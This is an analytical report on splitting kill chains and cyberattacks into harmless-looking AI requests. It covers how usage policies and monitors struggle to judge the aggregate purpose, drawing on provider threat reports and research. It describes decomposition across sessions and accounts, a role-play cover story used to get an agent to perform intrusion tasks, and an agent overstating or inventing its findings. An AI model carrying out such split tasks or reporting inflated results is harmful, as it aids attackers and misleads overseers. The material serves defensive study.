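# Splitting a kill chain into harmless-looking AI tasks, and how usage policies could judge the whole

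## What is a kill chain, and how can it be split into harmless-looking tasks?

A kill chain is the ordered series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Computer-security specialists later borrowed the military term for the steps of a network intrusion. Much of the work in either chain is ordinary office work, such as collecting and summarising reports, ranking what they describe and briefing the person who decides. AI systems now do such work quickly and well, and the companies that provide them publish usage policies, which set out what customers may use the systems for. A rule against planning attacks is easy to apply when a customer asks for help with an attack, but much harder when the customer asks for a translation on Monday, a list of place names on Tuesday and a summary on Wednesday, then combines the answers outside the system.

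### The military chain and the intrusion chain

The US military divides the kill chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The wording goes back to 1996, when Gen. Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's Chief of Staff, predicted that early in the 21st century it would be possible to find, fix or track, and target anything that moved on Earth. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), his remark became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later.

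The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes what each step must accomplish. Finding means detecting something that might be a target and nominating it for further study. Fixing means confirming what it is and locating it precisely enough to act. Tracking means keeping that location up to date, and if the trackers lose the target, they may have to go back to fixing or even finding. In the target step, which is often the slowest, staff choose an effect and a way to achieve it, check the plan against the law of war and the no-strike list, estimate collateral damage and obtain approval. Engaging means sending the order to whoever operates the weapon and seeing that it is carried out. Assessing means comparing the result with what was intended, and it may lead to a recommendation to attack again.

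The whole sequence can take an hour. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike in Baghdad on 7 April 2003. A supposed sighting of Saddam Hussein came in at about 2 p.m., a bomber changed course at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. its bombs had left a crater at the target. US forces captured Hussein alive eight months later, so the error occurred in the steps before the bombing.

The computer-security version dates from 2011. Three researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), divided an intrusion into seven phases:

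1. Reconnaissance: researching and selecting targets.
2. Weaponization: packing malicious code into a file that the intruder can deliver.
3. Delivery: getting that file to the victim.
4. Exploitation: triggering the code.
5. Installation: gaining a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: opening a channel through which the intruder can steer the compromised machine.
7. Actions on objectives: doing what the intruder came for, typically stealing data.

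Hutchins and colleagues wrote for defenders. Their main argument, reflected in the word "chain", was that an intruder has to complete every phase, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the intrusion. They also urged defenders to treat an intrusion as a progression through phases instead of a single event.

An AI provider might also stop an attack by refusing one necessary step, but it first has to recognise that step as part of an attack. The early steps look least like an attack. In the Lockheed Martin account, for example, reconnaissance includes searching through conference proceedings and mailing lists.

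### The intelligence cycle

The knowledge that moves a kill chain forward comes from the intelligence cycle, in which an organisation sets questions, collects information, processes it, analyses it and delivers the result to a decision-maker. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* lists six steps and the CIA's *The intelligence cycle* lists five. The difference is that the longer list counts evaluation as a separate step, although evaluation goes on throughout the cycle. Going by the Air Force's account of targeting, the cycle feeds the kill chain roughly as follows.

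| Step of the cycle | The work | Where it feeds the kill chain |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Decision-makers set questions and priorities | Find: collectors learn what to look for |
| Collection | Staff gather material, from satellite images to newspapers | Find, fix, track and assess |
| Processing | Staff translate, decode and sort the material into usable form | Find and fix: scattered mentions become one identified place or person |
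| Analysis | Analysts weigh the material and judge what it means | Fix and target: which candidates matter, and in what order |
| Dissemination | The finished product goes to the decision-maker | Target: the basis for approval |
| Evaluation | Users report what helped and what was missing | Assess, and the next round of find |

Engage is the only step that is not mainly intelligence work, and even there somebody has to confirm the target's identity. Assessment depends most on the intelligence cycle. The U.S. Air Force attributes delays in assessment to its dependence on every stage of the cycle, from planning to dissemination.

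The two processes also run in the other direction. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the job of a "targeter" in an intelligence agency, who finds and fixes people so that colleagues can collect more about them. This puts targeting at the front of the cycle. Anthropic adds that cost has protected people from this kind of attack more than secrecy has, because the data were often free or cheap but the analysts who could search and correlate them were expensive.

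### What a provider's reviewers can see

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs, including businesses that build products on its models and the people who use those products. Anthropic may warn a customer who breaks the policy, or limit, suspend or end their access.

Enforcement at scale depends on software. A guard model is a classifier that reads a text and a written policy and labels the text safe or unsafe. A monitor is a second system that reads an AI system's traffic and flags suspected misuse; a guard model can serve as one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) notes that monitors differ in how much they read and whether they retain any memory. They also differ in their false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases they wrongly flag. An operator can stop or escalate only a small fraction of harmless traffic,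 so a provider cannot solve the problem by setting its monitor to flag anything remotely suspicious.

How much a reviewer sees depends on what the record covers. A session is one conversation or agent run, and it normally starts without access to earlier ones. Isak and Dressman (2026) observe in *Magnet* that the AI agent starts afresh each time, while the person using it keeps everything from previous sessions. Account-level review is meant to correct for this by covering everything one customer has done, but attackers can also spread work over several accounts, a problem that *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) addresses. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, distinguish the requests that a service can link to one another from the party that actually receives the answers. The distinction matters because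 one attacker may hold many accounts and unrelated people may use the same account.

### Decomposition

Decomposition means dividing a goal into subtasks that achieve it together although none achieves it alone. Pramod and colleagues write this formally. Let $h$ be a harmful intent and $q_1, \dots, q_k$ the requests into which a user splits it. Then

$$\bigcup_i q_i \models h \quad \text{and} \quad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i,$$

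where $\models$ means "can accomplish". Isak and Dressman use a similar formula but count products instead of requests: the goal is the union of the artifacts, such as a finished web page or email, that the separate steps yield. They prefer products because a customer can word a request to suggest any intention, while the product still has to work.

Taken literally, the formula is too broad. Almost every goal takes several steps, and a request for working malware would satisfy its second half, since malware alone does not empty a bank account. Decomposition is a problem for a usage policy only if each piece would also pass review by itself. Sun and colleagues build this into their definition. They count a task only if the service refuses a direct request for it, the attacker's own model cannot complete it without help, and that model can divide it into requests that a reviewer, seeing each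 alone, ought to allow. If the attacker's model could complete the task alone, there would be no uplift, meaning how much more an actor achieves with the AI system than without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) tries to estimate uplift for real operators, whose cases the next section covers.

Only the pieces sent to a well-guarded provider have to look harmless. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult but innocent part of a task to a strong model and the easy but malicious part to a weaker one that seldom refused. In one test, the aim was to produce a program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. The stronger model only answered an ordinary programming question, so nobody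 had to trick it. One refusal may therefore not break the chain, since an attacker may be able to get the refused step from another provider.

Decomposition differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. In a jailbreak, a customer disguises one forbidden request so that the model answers it. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by what counts as success. A jailbreak succeeds when the model produces a specific forbidden output, whereas decomposition succeeds when the attacker infers forbidden knowledge from permitted answers. A better filter could therefore catch the forbidden text that a jailbreak leaves in the log, but decomposition may leave no such text. In the paper's experiment on hazardous biology questions, which used the same small model to run both attacks, decomposition triggered the filters 0.34 times per attack,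 compared with 1.15 for a standard jailbreaking method, and extracted more information. *LLM Censorship* (2023) had already described the underlying idea as "mosaic prompting", which means combining permissible outputs into an impermissible one.

In gradual escalation, a customer starts with innocent requests and moves by small steps towards something the model would have refused at the start. The last steps are openly harmful, and one transcript contains the whole progression. Decomposition, by contrast, needs no harmful last step, and its pieces can be in separate sessions, although some researchers, including Pramod and colleagues, also study decomposition within a single conversation.

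Isak and Dressman tested how separating the subtasks affects nine models' success rates. The two goals were a phishing kit and an improvised incendiary weapon, and an attempt counted as successful if it yielded at least half of the components. The average success rate was 18.7% when the models received all the subtasks in a single prompt, 26% when they received them over successive turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when they received them in separate sessions. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures when the subtasks were separated, which fits the explanation that a model refuses more readily when it is given the full plan. Two of the nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful rise in success.

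Honest division of labour is the hardest to tell apart from decomposition, because it has the same structure. A manager who parcels out a project meets both parts of the formula, except that the goal is decent. AI agents routinely do the same when they delegate to other agents. Sun and colleagues included such cases in their test, which had 91 harmful tasks that needed 365 distinct pieces of functionality, and 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces. A policy that treated splitting work as suspicious in itself would mostly affect people doing honest work.

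### Two clients with the same requests

A flood-relief agency and a group planning attacks could send the same six requests to the same AI provider over a few days. Each has field reports in a language its staff read poorly, and asks the AI to translate the reports, extract the place names, merge the duplicates, summarise what is known about each site, rank the sites by importance, and draft a briefing.

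For the agency, the sites are settlements cut off by water, the most important are those most in need, and the director uses the briefing to send out boats. The other group uses the same kind of list to choose targets. In both cases, the requests follow the intelligence cycle. Translation, extraction and merging are processing, the summaries and ranking are analysis, and the briefing is dissemination. The agency's work also resembles a kill chain, with delivery in place of the strike. The U.S. Air Force states that the six steps apply equally to nonlethal uses of military capabilities, including airdrop.

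The six requests produce only a briefing. The group carries out the rest of the kill chain, including the attack itself. That is why each request looks ordinary and why the aggregate purpose, the end that the tasks serve together, appears in none of them.

The relief agency and the attackers can send identical requests for different purposes, so any rule based only on the text of the requests must either refuse both or serve both.

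Sun and colleagues prove a related result about two worlds in which a service receives the same requests from the same accounts in the same order, but a single attacker pools the answers in only one of them. No rule that uses only the service's own records can distinguish the two worlds, however much computing power it has. Their attacker hides the connection between the pieces, and a provider that could see it would know which harmful task the pieces complete. In the two-client example, seeing the connection would not help. Each customer may send everything from one account in one session, and a reviewer who reads all of it will find a competent briefing that would serve a rescue or a raid equally well. The difference is in how the customer uses the briefing, which happens after the last answer has left the provider's system.

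Real requests usually contain more clues to their purpose. The reports may describe guard posts instead of water levels, or the customer may explain what "importance" means. Without such clues, reading the requests more closely won't reveal their purpose. The provider then needs reliable knowledge of who the customer is, for example, or some control over what happens to the finished work.

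## What do the documented cases show?

Attackers have split work into harmless-looking requests, and AI providers have caught some of them. In other documented cases, customers made mostly ordinary requests for research, summaries and paperwork because they needed them, and nobody seems to have split the work to disguise it.

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of its cases are directly relevant to splitting an attack into separate tasks. The company gives each actor a label beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". The main precedent is an espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

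### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

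The operators built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The framework used Claude to divide each attack into technical tasks and passed them to other instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, and the instance that carried it out was not given the wider plan. The framework kept track of the attack and combined the results across sessions. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

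The operators deceived Claude with a cover story as well as by splitting up the attack. Tasks such as checking login details seemed innocent partly because the operators presented them as routine technical requests. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part, so the campaign is better evidence about splitting combined with a cover story than about splitting alone.

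Anthropic eventually detected the attack because of its sustained pace. At the attack's peak, the framework sent thousands of requests, at several per second. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and affected organisations. An analyst who asks for one briefing a day would produce no such signal. The automation also made extra work for the attackers, who had to check Claude's reports because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them.

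### Work split to hide its purpose

The clearest case in the September 2026 report concerns a group in northern Yemen (GTG-87001) with three weapons programmes, one for a guided rocket and two for longer-range missiles. The group used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance and control software. It ran several instances at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic says the group hid its goals and which products the software was for, and spread the work over several sessions so that no single session revealed its full intent. Safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

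The evidence of splitting is thinner in the case of a China-based actor (GTG-17002) who built targeting software for electronic warfare and for suppressing air defences. Anthropic believes the actor was a defence researcher and found links to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. The actor went through 12 versions of a suite of about 16 modules that, among other things, ranked an opponent's sites by value and vulnerability and calculated which to suppress first. Partway through, the actor changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases.

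Anthropic says this is one of four cases in which the actors spread their work over many sessions to hide what they were really developing. But its account of this case describes no splitting and reports no refusals, and a scenario that names targets in Taiwan does little to hide the purpose of the work.

Anthropic maps the suite onto the joint targeting cycle, the military planning loop that runs from setting objectives, through choosing and ranking targets, to assessing the results. In the two-client example, the flood-relief agency and the attackers would have to send their reports to the provider each time they wanted a new ranking. This actor instead asked for software that does the ranking, and could then run it without sending the provider anything. The actor had also connected the suite to a separate AI model on an internal network.

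The third case offers the most direct comparison between openly malicious requests and fragmented ones. An Iranian actor (GTG-30006) used free accounts, spread across 16 single-operator organisations, to develop malware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. The actor broke the projects into web-development requests that Anthropic calls "individually benign". Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious direct requests, but the safeguards performed less consistently when the actor fragmented the work and continued it in later, smaller sessions. Anthropic says the actor used Claude to build and test the tools, but not to run live operations.

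This fits Isak and Dressman's experiment, in which models completed more of a harmful project when the subtasks arrived in separate sessions. But Anthropic does not say how many direct requests "nine out of ten" is based on, and it gives no refusal rate for the fragments, so outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards stopped most of the fragments or hardly any. Allowing a fragment was also not necessarily a mistake, because a reviewer who saw only that fragment should have allowed it if it was benign.

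In another Iranian case, where Anthropic does not describe deliberate splitting, requests were again more likely to fail when they stated their purpose. Two units that Anthropic associates with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies (GTG-34007) used 16 accounts to build surveillance systems and analyse social media. One unit analysed more than 155,000 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but many requests for surveillance software succeeded.

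### Routine work for a harmful end

The remaining three cases consist largely of routine research and clerical work. Anthropic reports no refusals in any of them and does not say that the actors divided the work to deceive Claude.

An actor linked to Iran (GTG-30005) used Claude to collect and analyse public information about US naval forces in the region and turn it into handbooks with targeting recommendations. The material included names of US personnel taken from captions on public military photographs, a list of websites that exposed ship movements, and published weaknesses in shipboard systems. Compiling it without AI would have taken considerable staff time. The actor used the same account to design parts of a domestic mass-surveillance platform for the Iranian state. Someone reviewing the whole account would have seen both projects, and each makes an innocent explanation for the other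 less plausible.

The directed-energy case (GTG-17003) comes closest to the two-client example. Directed-energy weapons use concentrated energy, such as high-power microwaves, against targets such as drones. A China-based actor, who claimed to be a defence-intelligence writer and editor in charge of a team of three, asked about foreign weapons of this kind over dozens of sessions. The actor also asked who supplied the parts and who owned the suppliers. Claude helped edit intelligence products and draft briefings in Chinese, including a 23-page report for leadership. Anthropic maps the work onto the intelligence cycle, from tasking and collection through processing and analysis to dissemination.

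A defence journalist or a think tank could have asked many of the same questions, but the context gave clues to their purpose. The briefings were for restricted circulation among senior party, military or state-security leaders, and the actor wanted to reverse-engineer a weapon and develop countermeasures to it. Even so, Anthropic describes intelligence collection on a foreign weapons programme, which is several steps away from an attack.

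In the procurement case (GTG-27006), a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes in three languages and write tender documents. The goods had both civilian and military uses, and the customers were probably in the Russian government and defence industry. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems "individually mundane". The actor deceived the suppliers by using Claude to draft quote requests that concealed the goods' final recipients. But in briefings to the bureau's director, which Claude also helped write, the actor openly described the arrangement as a way around European trade controls.

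In another case from the same report, a China-based operator (GTG-14020) had Claude translate, summarise and format material about Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures. Anthropic assessed that one person using templates did the work of a team of analysts. Translating an article about a cardinal is harmless by itself, and a reviewer who read only the translations would have missed the purpose. The templates made it obvious, because each had a space for leverage that officials could exploit against the person described.

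### How Anthropic found the activity

Anthropic banned accounts in all six cases. It says much less about what first drew its attention to them.

| Case | How Anthropic found it | What followed, apart from a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen guidance software (GTG-87001) | Internal investigation into suspected weapons development | Anthropic shared threat information with partners, but the group already had simulation tools that worked offline |
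| Air-defence targeting suite (GTG-17002) | Internal investigation into suspected weapons development; content that safeguards flagged helped to identify the actor | Anthropic used the findings to improve its safeguards |
| Iranian surveillance tooling (GTG-30006) | Not stated | Anthropic improved its safeguards and shared findings with partners |
| Naval targeting handbooks (GTG-30005) | An investigation whose starting point is not stated | Anthropic developed new detections and shared intelligence with governments |
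| Directed-energy briefings (GTG-17003) | Not stated | Anthropic added monitoring for related accounts |
| Russian procurement (GTG-27006) | Not stated | Anthropic added monitoring for attempts to open new accounts |

Anthropic needed outside help in some of its other cases. It found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, and a Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. Outside groups can see the articles, accounts or weapons that result from the work, but the provider often can't.

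Geography also makes these cases easier to act on than the two-client example. Anthropic links five of the six actors to China, Russia or Iran, where it does not offer its services. It banned the procurement manager for breaking its rules on supported regions as well as its usage policy. A provider that can remove a customer for being in an unsupported country does not have to decide what all the customer's requests were for. The cases therefore provide little evidence of how Anthropic would treat a customer in a supported country who asked for the same briefings.

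A ban may also come too late or not last. Anthropic describes a consultant who used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on local AI models, so the ban stopped further design work but did not affect the deployed system. In a biology case, the operator of a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude regained access within days of losing its accounts. The operator later changed the software to send biology requests to more permissive models.

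### Reports from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

In October 2025, OpenAI described a case that closely parallels the Iranian malware case. A Russian-speaking operator, apparently affiliated with criminal groups, wanted ChatGPT to help develop malware. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the model refused direct requests, so the operator asked for building blocks of code and then probably assembled them elsewhere. The company says that some of these outputs would be malicious only if someone used them that way outside its platform. It found no evidence that ChatGPT gave the operator abilities unavailable from public sources. Any uplift was probably in speed and convenience.

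That operator returned to the same code across conversations from a small number of accounts, which made the conversations easier to link. In an earlier campaign that OpenAI named ScopeCreep, Russian-speaking malware developers made this harder. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* reports that they signed up with temporary email accounts and used each ChatGPT account for one conversation, making a small improvement each time. Reviewing a whole account would be little help against people who discard it after a single conversation.

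Influence operations also use AI for clerical work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one group of accounts, probably run by staff of a private Chinese technology company, that generated social media comments about data centres and electricity prices. The group also used ChatGPT to extract usernames, tidy up links and format data for worksheets. The model refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. The operators revealed more in the work reports they asked ChatGPT to edit, which discussed their objectives and how to keep their accounts from being shut down.

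A Russian operation that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 was even more lopsided. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. Together with the Moscow procurement manager's briefings, these cases suggest that the dissemination step can be the most revealing, because people who hide their purpose from outsiders still have to explain it to their bosses. More careful operators could write those reports themselves, though, and a provider would be less likely to catch them.

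Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes an unidentified actor who used the company's Gemini model to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the same actor target all those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The campaign made clear the purpose of the search, which the search alone had left open. Google could connect the two because it also tracks phishing campaigns, which a company that sees only its own model's traffic cannot do.

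Other examples from Google stay ambiguous for longer. A North Korean group that impersonates recruiters used Gemini to research defence companies, technical job roles and salaries, as a real recruiter would. Google says this makes it harder to tell professional research from reconnaissance. Google also found malware that sends Gemini a fixed request for code, which it considers unlikely to seem malicious without the context.

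Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes North Korean workers who obtain remote IT jobs under false identities, then use AI to translate messages, answer colleagues' emails and complete coding tasks. Honest employees make the same requests, and the harm lies in who is making them. Microsoft says these uses are "not always inherently malicious" but still support the wider operation. It also reports that attackers try to get past safeguards by chaining instructions across several interactions. After a break-in, attackers use AI to summarise stolen files and decide which are most valuable. Microsoft finds that people generally still control the objectives and the choice of targets.

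The companies' assessments have changed quickly. In February 2026, Google had seen no state-backed group achieve a breakthrough with AI, and in March Microsoft had not yet observed attackers using AI agents at scale. By November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described a shift to autonomous attacks. As attackers hand more work to agents, the software increasingly splits the tasks itself, as it did in the 2025 espionage campaign. GTG-10007, one of the Chinese espionage groups in Anthropic's September report, routinely had a lead agent divide reconnaissance among many other agents. The group also saved its target lists and instructions between sessions, so each new session could start from the results of earlier ones.

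### Limits of the evidence

Providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel. It also studied a larger sample of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it included only accounts for which it had enough detail to identify the techniques. Splitting work well hides that detail from investigators, so the sample probably underrepresents the people who do it most successfully. Neither source can show what share of misuse involves splitting.

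For the same reason, the published cases may make purposes look easier to recognise than they are. The Moscow manager wrote about evading trade controls, and the Taiwan scenario was in the software. Anthropic says in its biology chapter that openly malicious intent is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor, while more capable actors ask for help in ways that look beneficial.

Each provider also sees only part of a programme. Anthropic says it had a limited view of the Yemen group's overall programme, and OpenAI could not verify what its malware developer did outside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that actors may use different AI models at different stages. A network of fraudulent dating apps in Anthropic's report (GTG-15001) used three models: Claude played the invented partners, a second company's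 model suggested replies for hired workers, and a third model edited the pictures. The instructions to Claude resembled an ordinary companionship app's, and no single exchange revealed the money-making scheme or the deception.

Sometimes the provider does not know whose request it is reading. Anthropic found that one reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, and that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had been secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude. One of those customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was using camera footage to judge whether a tracked person was behaving abnormally. The customer believed that a Moonshot model was doing the analysis. In such cases, judging all of an account's requests together would mix many people's purposes.

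The providers also judged for themselves who the actors were and how much the AI helped them. They often say how confident they are, and OpenAI says it could not establish the precise affiliation of one of its two Chinese groups. Some findings have outside support. For example, Anthropic's account of a commercial surveillance platform closely matches a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories. But the evidence for the six cases of split work comes mainly from Anthropic, which has an interest in how readers interpret them. It uses the report to defend its safeguards and to argue for restricting its most capable biology tools to vetted users.

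The largest gap in the documented cases is the number of operations that nobody noticed. A provider that caught nearly every split operation could publish much the same report as one that caught very few, because both would describe only what they found. The cases show that people split work to get past safeguards and that some of it gets through. To measure how often this succeeds, researchers need controlled tests in which they know every fragment, including those a monitor misses.

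## How much do analysis, summarising and ranking contribute to an attack?

How much a translation, summary or ranked list contributes to an attack depends on what the attacker lacks, and the number of steps between the task and the attack is a poor guide to it. An army with plenty of bombs and too few targets gains a great deal from a better target list, even though the list hurts nobody by itself and the person who writes it may be several steps away from whoever fires the weapon. The same list would add almost nothing for an armed group that already has many targets but no explosives.

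### Labour as a limit on who can be targeted

In late 2023, the Israeli military had the bombs but was running low on targets in Gaza. A December 2024 investigation by The Washington Post describes the military's "target bank", a list of tunnels, homes and other sites that analysts had compiled over years. Analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that an AI system called the Gospel produced 100 a day. His figures suggest that analysts' labour had limited the number of targets, though he was boasting and the figures don't show whether the targets were sound.

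Yossi Sariel, who later commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, had made the same diagnosis in a book published under a pen name, describing a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, explains how this bottleneck affected who could be attacked. In earlier wars, the military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and staff could investigate those few dozen people one by one. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the military decided to target every member of Hamas's armed wing, whatever their rank, which meant tens of thousands of people. This policy change came first, so software did not prompt it, but software did remove a practical obstacle to carrying it out.

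The US military's Maven system saved labour on a similar scale. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people using it performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war.

The labour needed to identify people who post online under pseudonyms also protects them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) call this "practical obscurity" in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. An investigator could work out who someone is, but doing so for everyone would take too much labour. As analysis takes less labour, Anthropic expects that individuals and small groups could attempt work previously beyond them, and that well-resourced agencies could exploit data they already hold but have never had the staff to read.

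### Tests of finding and locating people

Anthropic tested this argument in September 2026 by evaluating models on the "find" and "fix" steps. In other evaluations, models wrote software for simulated drones. The models included several of Anthropic's own, as well as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without sending requests to a provider.

In the "find" test, a model had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person and sort people into categories, such as targets of interest and their close associates. Anthropic generated 200 tasks with artificial posts from four platforms, set in fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. It scored models on how many of the true links they found and how many of their proposed links were correct. Claude Mythos Preview did best. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, performed about as well as the leading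 models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, where the evidence was noisier and the invented people were better at hiding their identities. Kimi K3 was closer to the leaders at sorting people into categories.

The median task contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about 2.5 hours just to read. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes on average to deliver a full assessment of a task that size. These times don't show that the model was as accurate as an analyst. The posts were repetitive and unnatural, so Anthropic treats the scores as a rough comparison between models rather than a measure of how they would perform on real accounts.

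The "fix" tests used real material. In one, models had to locate 6,000 photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr without search tools or embedded location data. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km. Anthropic had no human results for these photographs, so it used published results from GeoGuessr, a game in which players locate street scenes, as a comparison. The top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 km. These players saw different images and could move around the scene, while the models saw a single frame.

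In the other test, models had to locate the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of their posts. They could use a restricted search tool. The posts came from a public 2010 dataset, so Anthropic checked whether models had memorised it and found no sign that they had. As a baseline, always guessing New York City gave a median error of 727 km.

| Model | Photos: median error | Photos placed within 1 km | Posts: median error |
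|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |

A second open-weight model, GLM 5.2, had a median error of 31 km on the posts, almost the same as Sonnet 5.

An error of 20 or 37 km identifies a metropolitan area at best, which is too imprecise for a strike. People whom a model can place much more precisely are at greater risk. At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 of the Twitter users, or 8%, within 1 km of home. Most of them had mentioned a street, a venue or a student residence. Another 17 were located from clues such as slang, transit lines and local sports teams. Anthropic attributes the remaining 23 mostly to luck, and without them the share falls to under 7%.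 The restrictions on searching may have limited the models' accuracy. Some models tried to identify users by name to locate them, and two searched genealogy records for a surname from a user's memorial post for a grandmother.

Anthropic says these tests resemble searching large cities for people to monitor further. They do not test whether a model can pinpoint someone on a battlefield in near real time. They cover much of the kill chain's "find" step and only the beginning of "fix".

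### What the AI adds

Anthropic also says its evaluations do not measure uplift directly. Measuring uplift would require a comparison with actors working without the model, and the result would depend heavily on what they used instead.

In their deanonymisation experiments, Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each person's account among about 89,000 on the discussion site Hacker News, after removing names, links and other direct identifiers from the accounts. When 99% of the matches a method proposed had to be correct, an older statistical method identified 0.1% of the people, while a system built from language models identified 45.1%.

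That is an enormous gain over older software, but probably a much smaller one over a patient investigator pursuing one person, because the models exploit the same clues a skilled investigator would notice. The difference between them is cost. In a separate test, the researchers used an AI agent that searched the web for $1 to $4 a profile and did in minutes what could take a person hours. A prominent dissident may already have been under investigation, so cheap analysis adds most to the risk for people who were never worth the expense of an investigator.

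These figures probably overstate the danger to people who try hard to stay anonymous, since everyone in the LinkedIn test had publicly linked the two accounts before the researchers removed the link. The experiments are still relevant to decomposition because the system works by summarising, searching and ranking, which all resemble ordinary use, so Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can block it. They also describe earlier work in which a researcher identified 6 of 24 scientists from partly redacted interviews, getting past a model's safeguards by splitting the job into benign tasks.

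### Why ranking differs from summarising

A ranking affects which documents someone opens at all. If there is more material than time, nobody examines the items at the bottom, so nobody finds out if one of them belonged at the top. A summary affects how someone understands a document and can hide things too, but a reader who doubts it can open the original.

In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split the posting histories of Reddit users in two and tried to match the halves. Software first ranked 10,000 candidates by similarity, then passed the top 15 to a language model, which chose among them. The correct candidate was in the top 15 about 80% of the time. In the other 20% or so of cases, the ranking had already excluded the right person, so the model could not have found them however well it reasoned.

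In the two-client example, suppose the flood-relief agency has boats for ten settlements. If the AI misreads a field report and ranks a desperate village eleventh, that village gets no boat, and a director who reads only the briefing has no reason to suspect a mistake. The group planning attacks also has limited means, so the order of its list affects which sites it attacks. Unlike translation, ranking also requires a criterion, so it brings the AI closer to the customer's purpose.

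### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's military uses systems whose rankings feed directly into strikes. Human Rights Watch (2024) explains that the Gospel lists buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Lavender appears to find what people already suspected by the military have in common, then look for others who resemble them. Being in a chat group with a suspected militant could raise someone's score, as could repeatedly changing phones or addresses.

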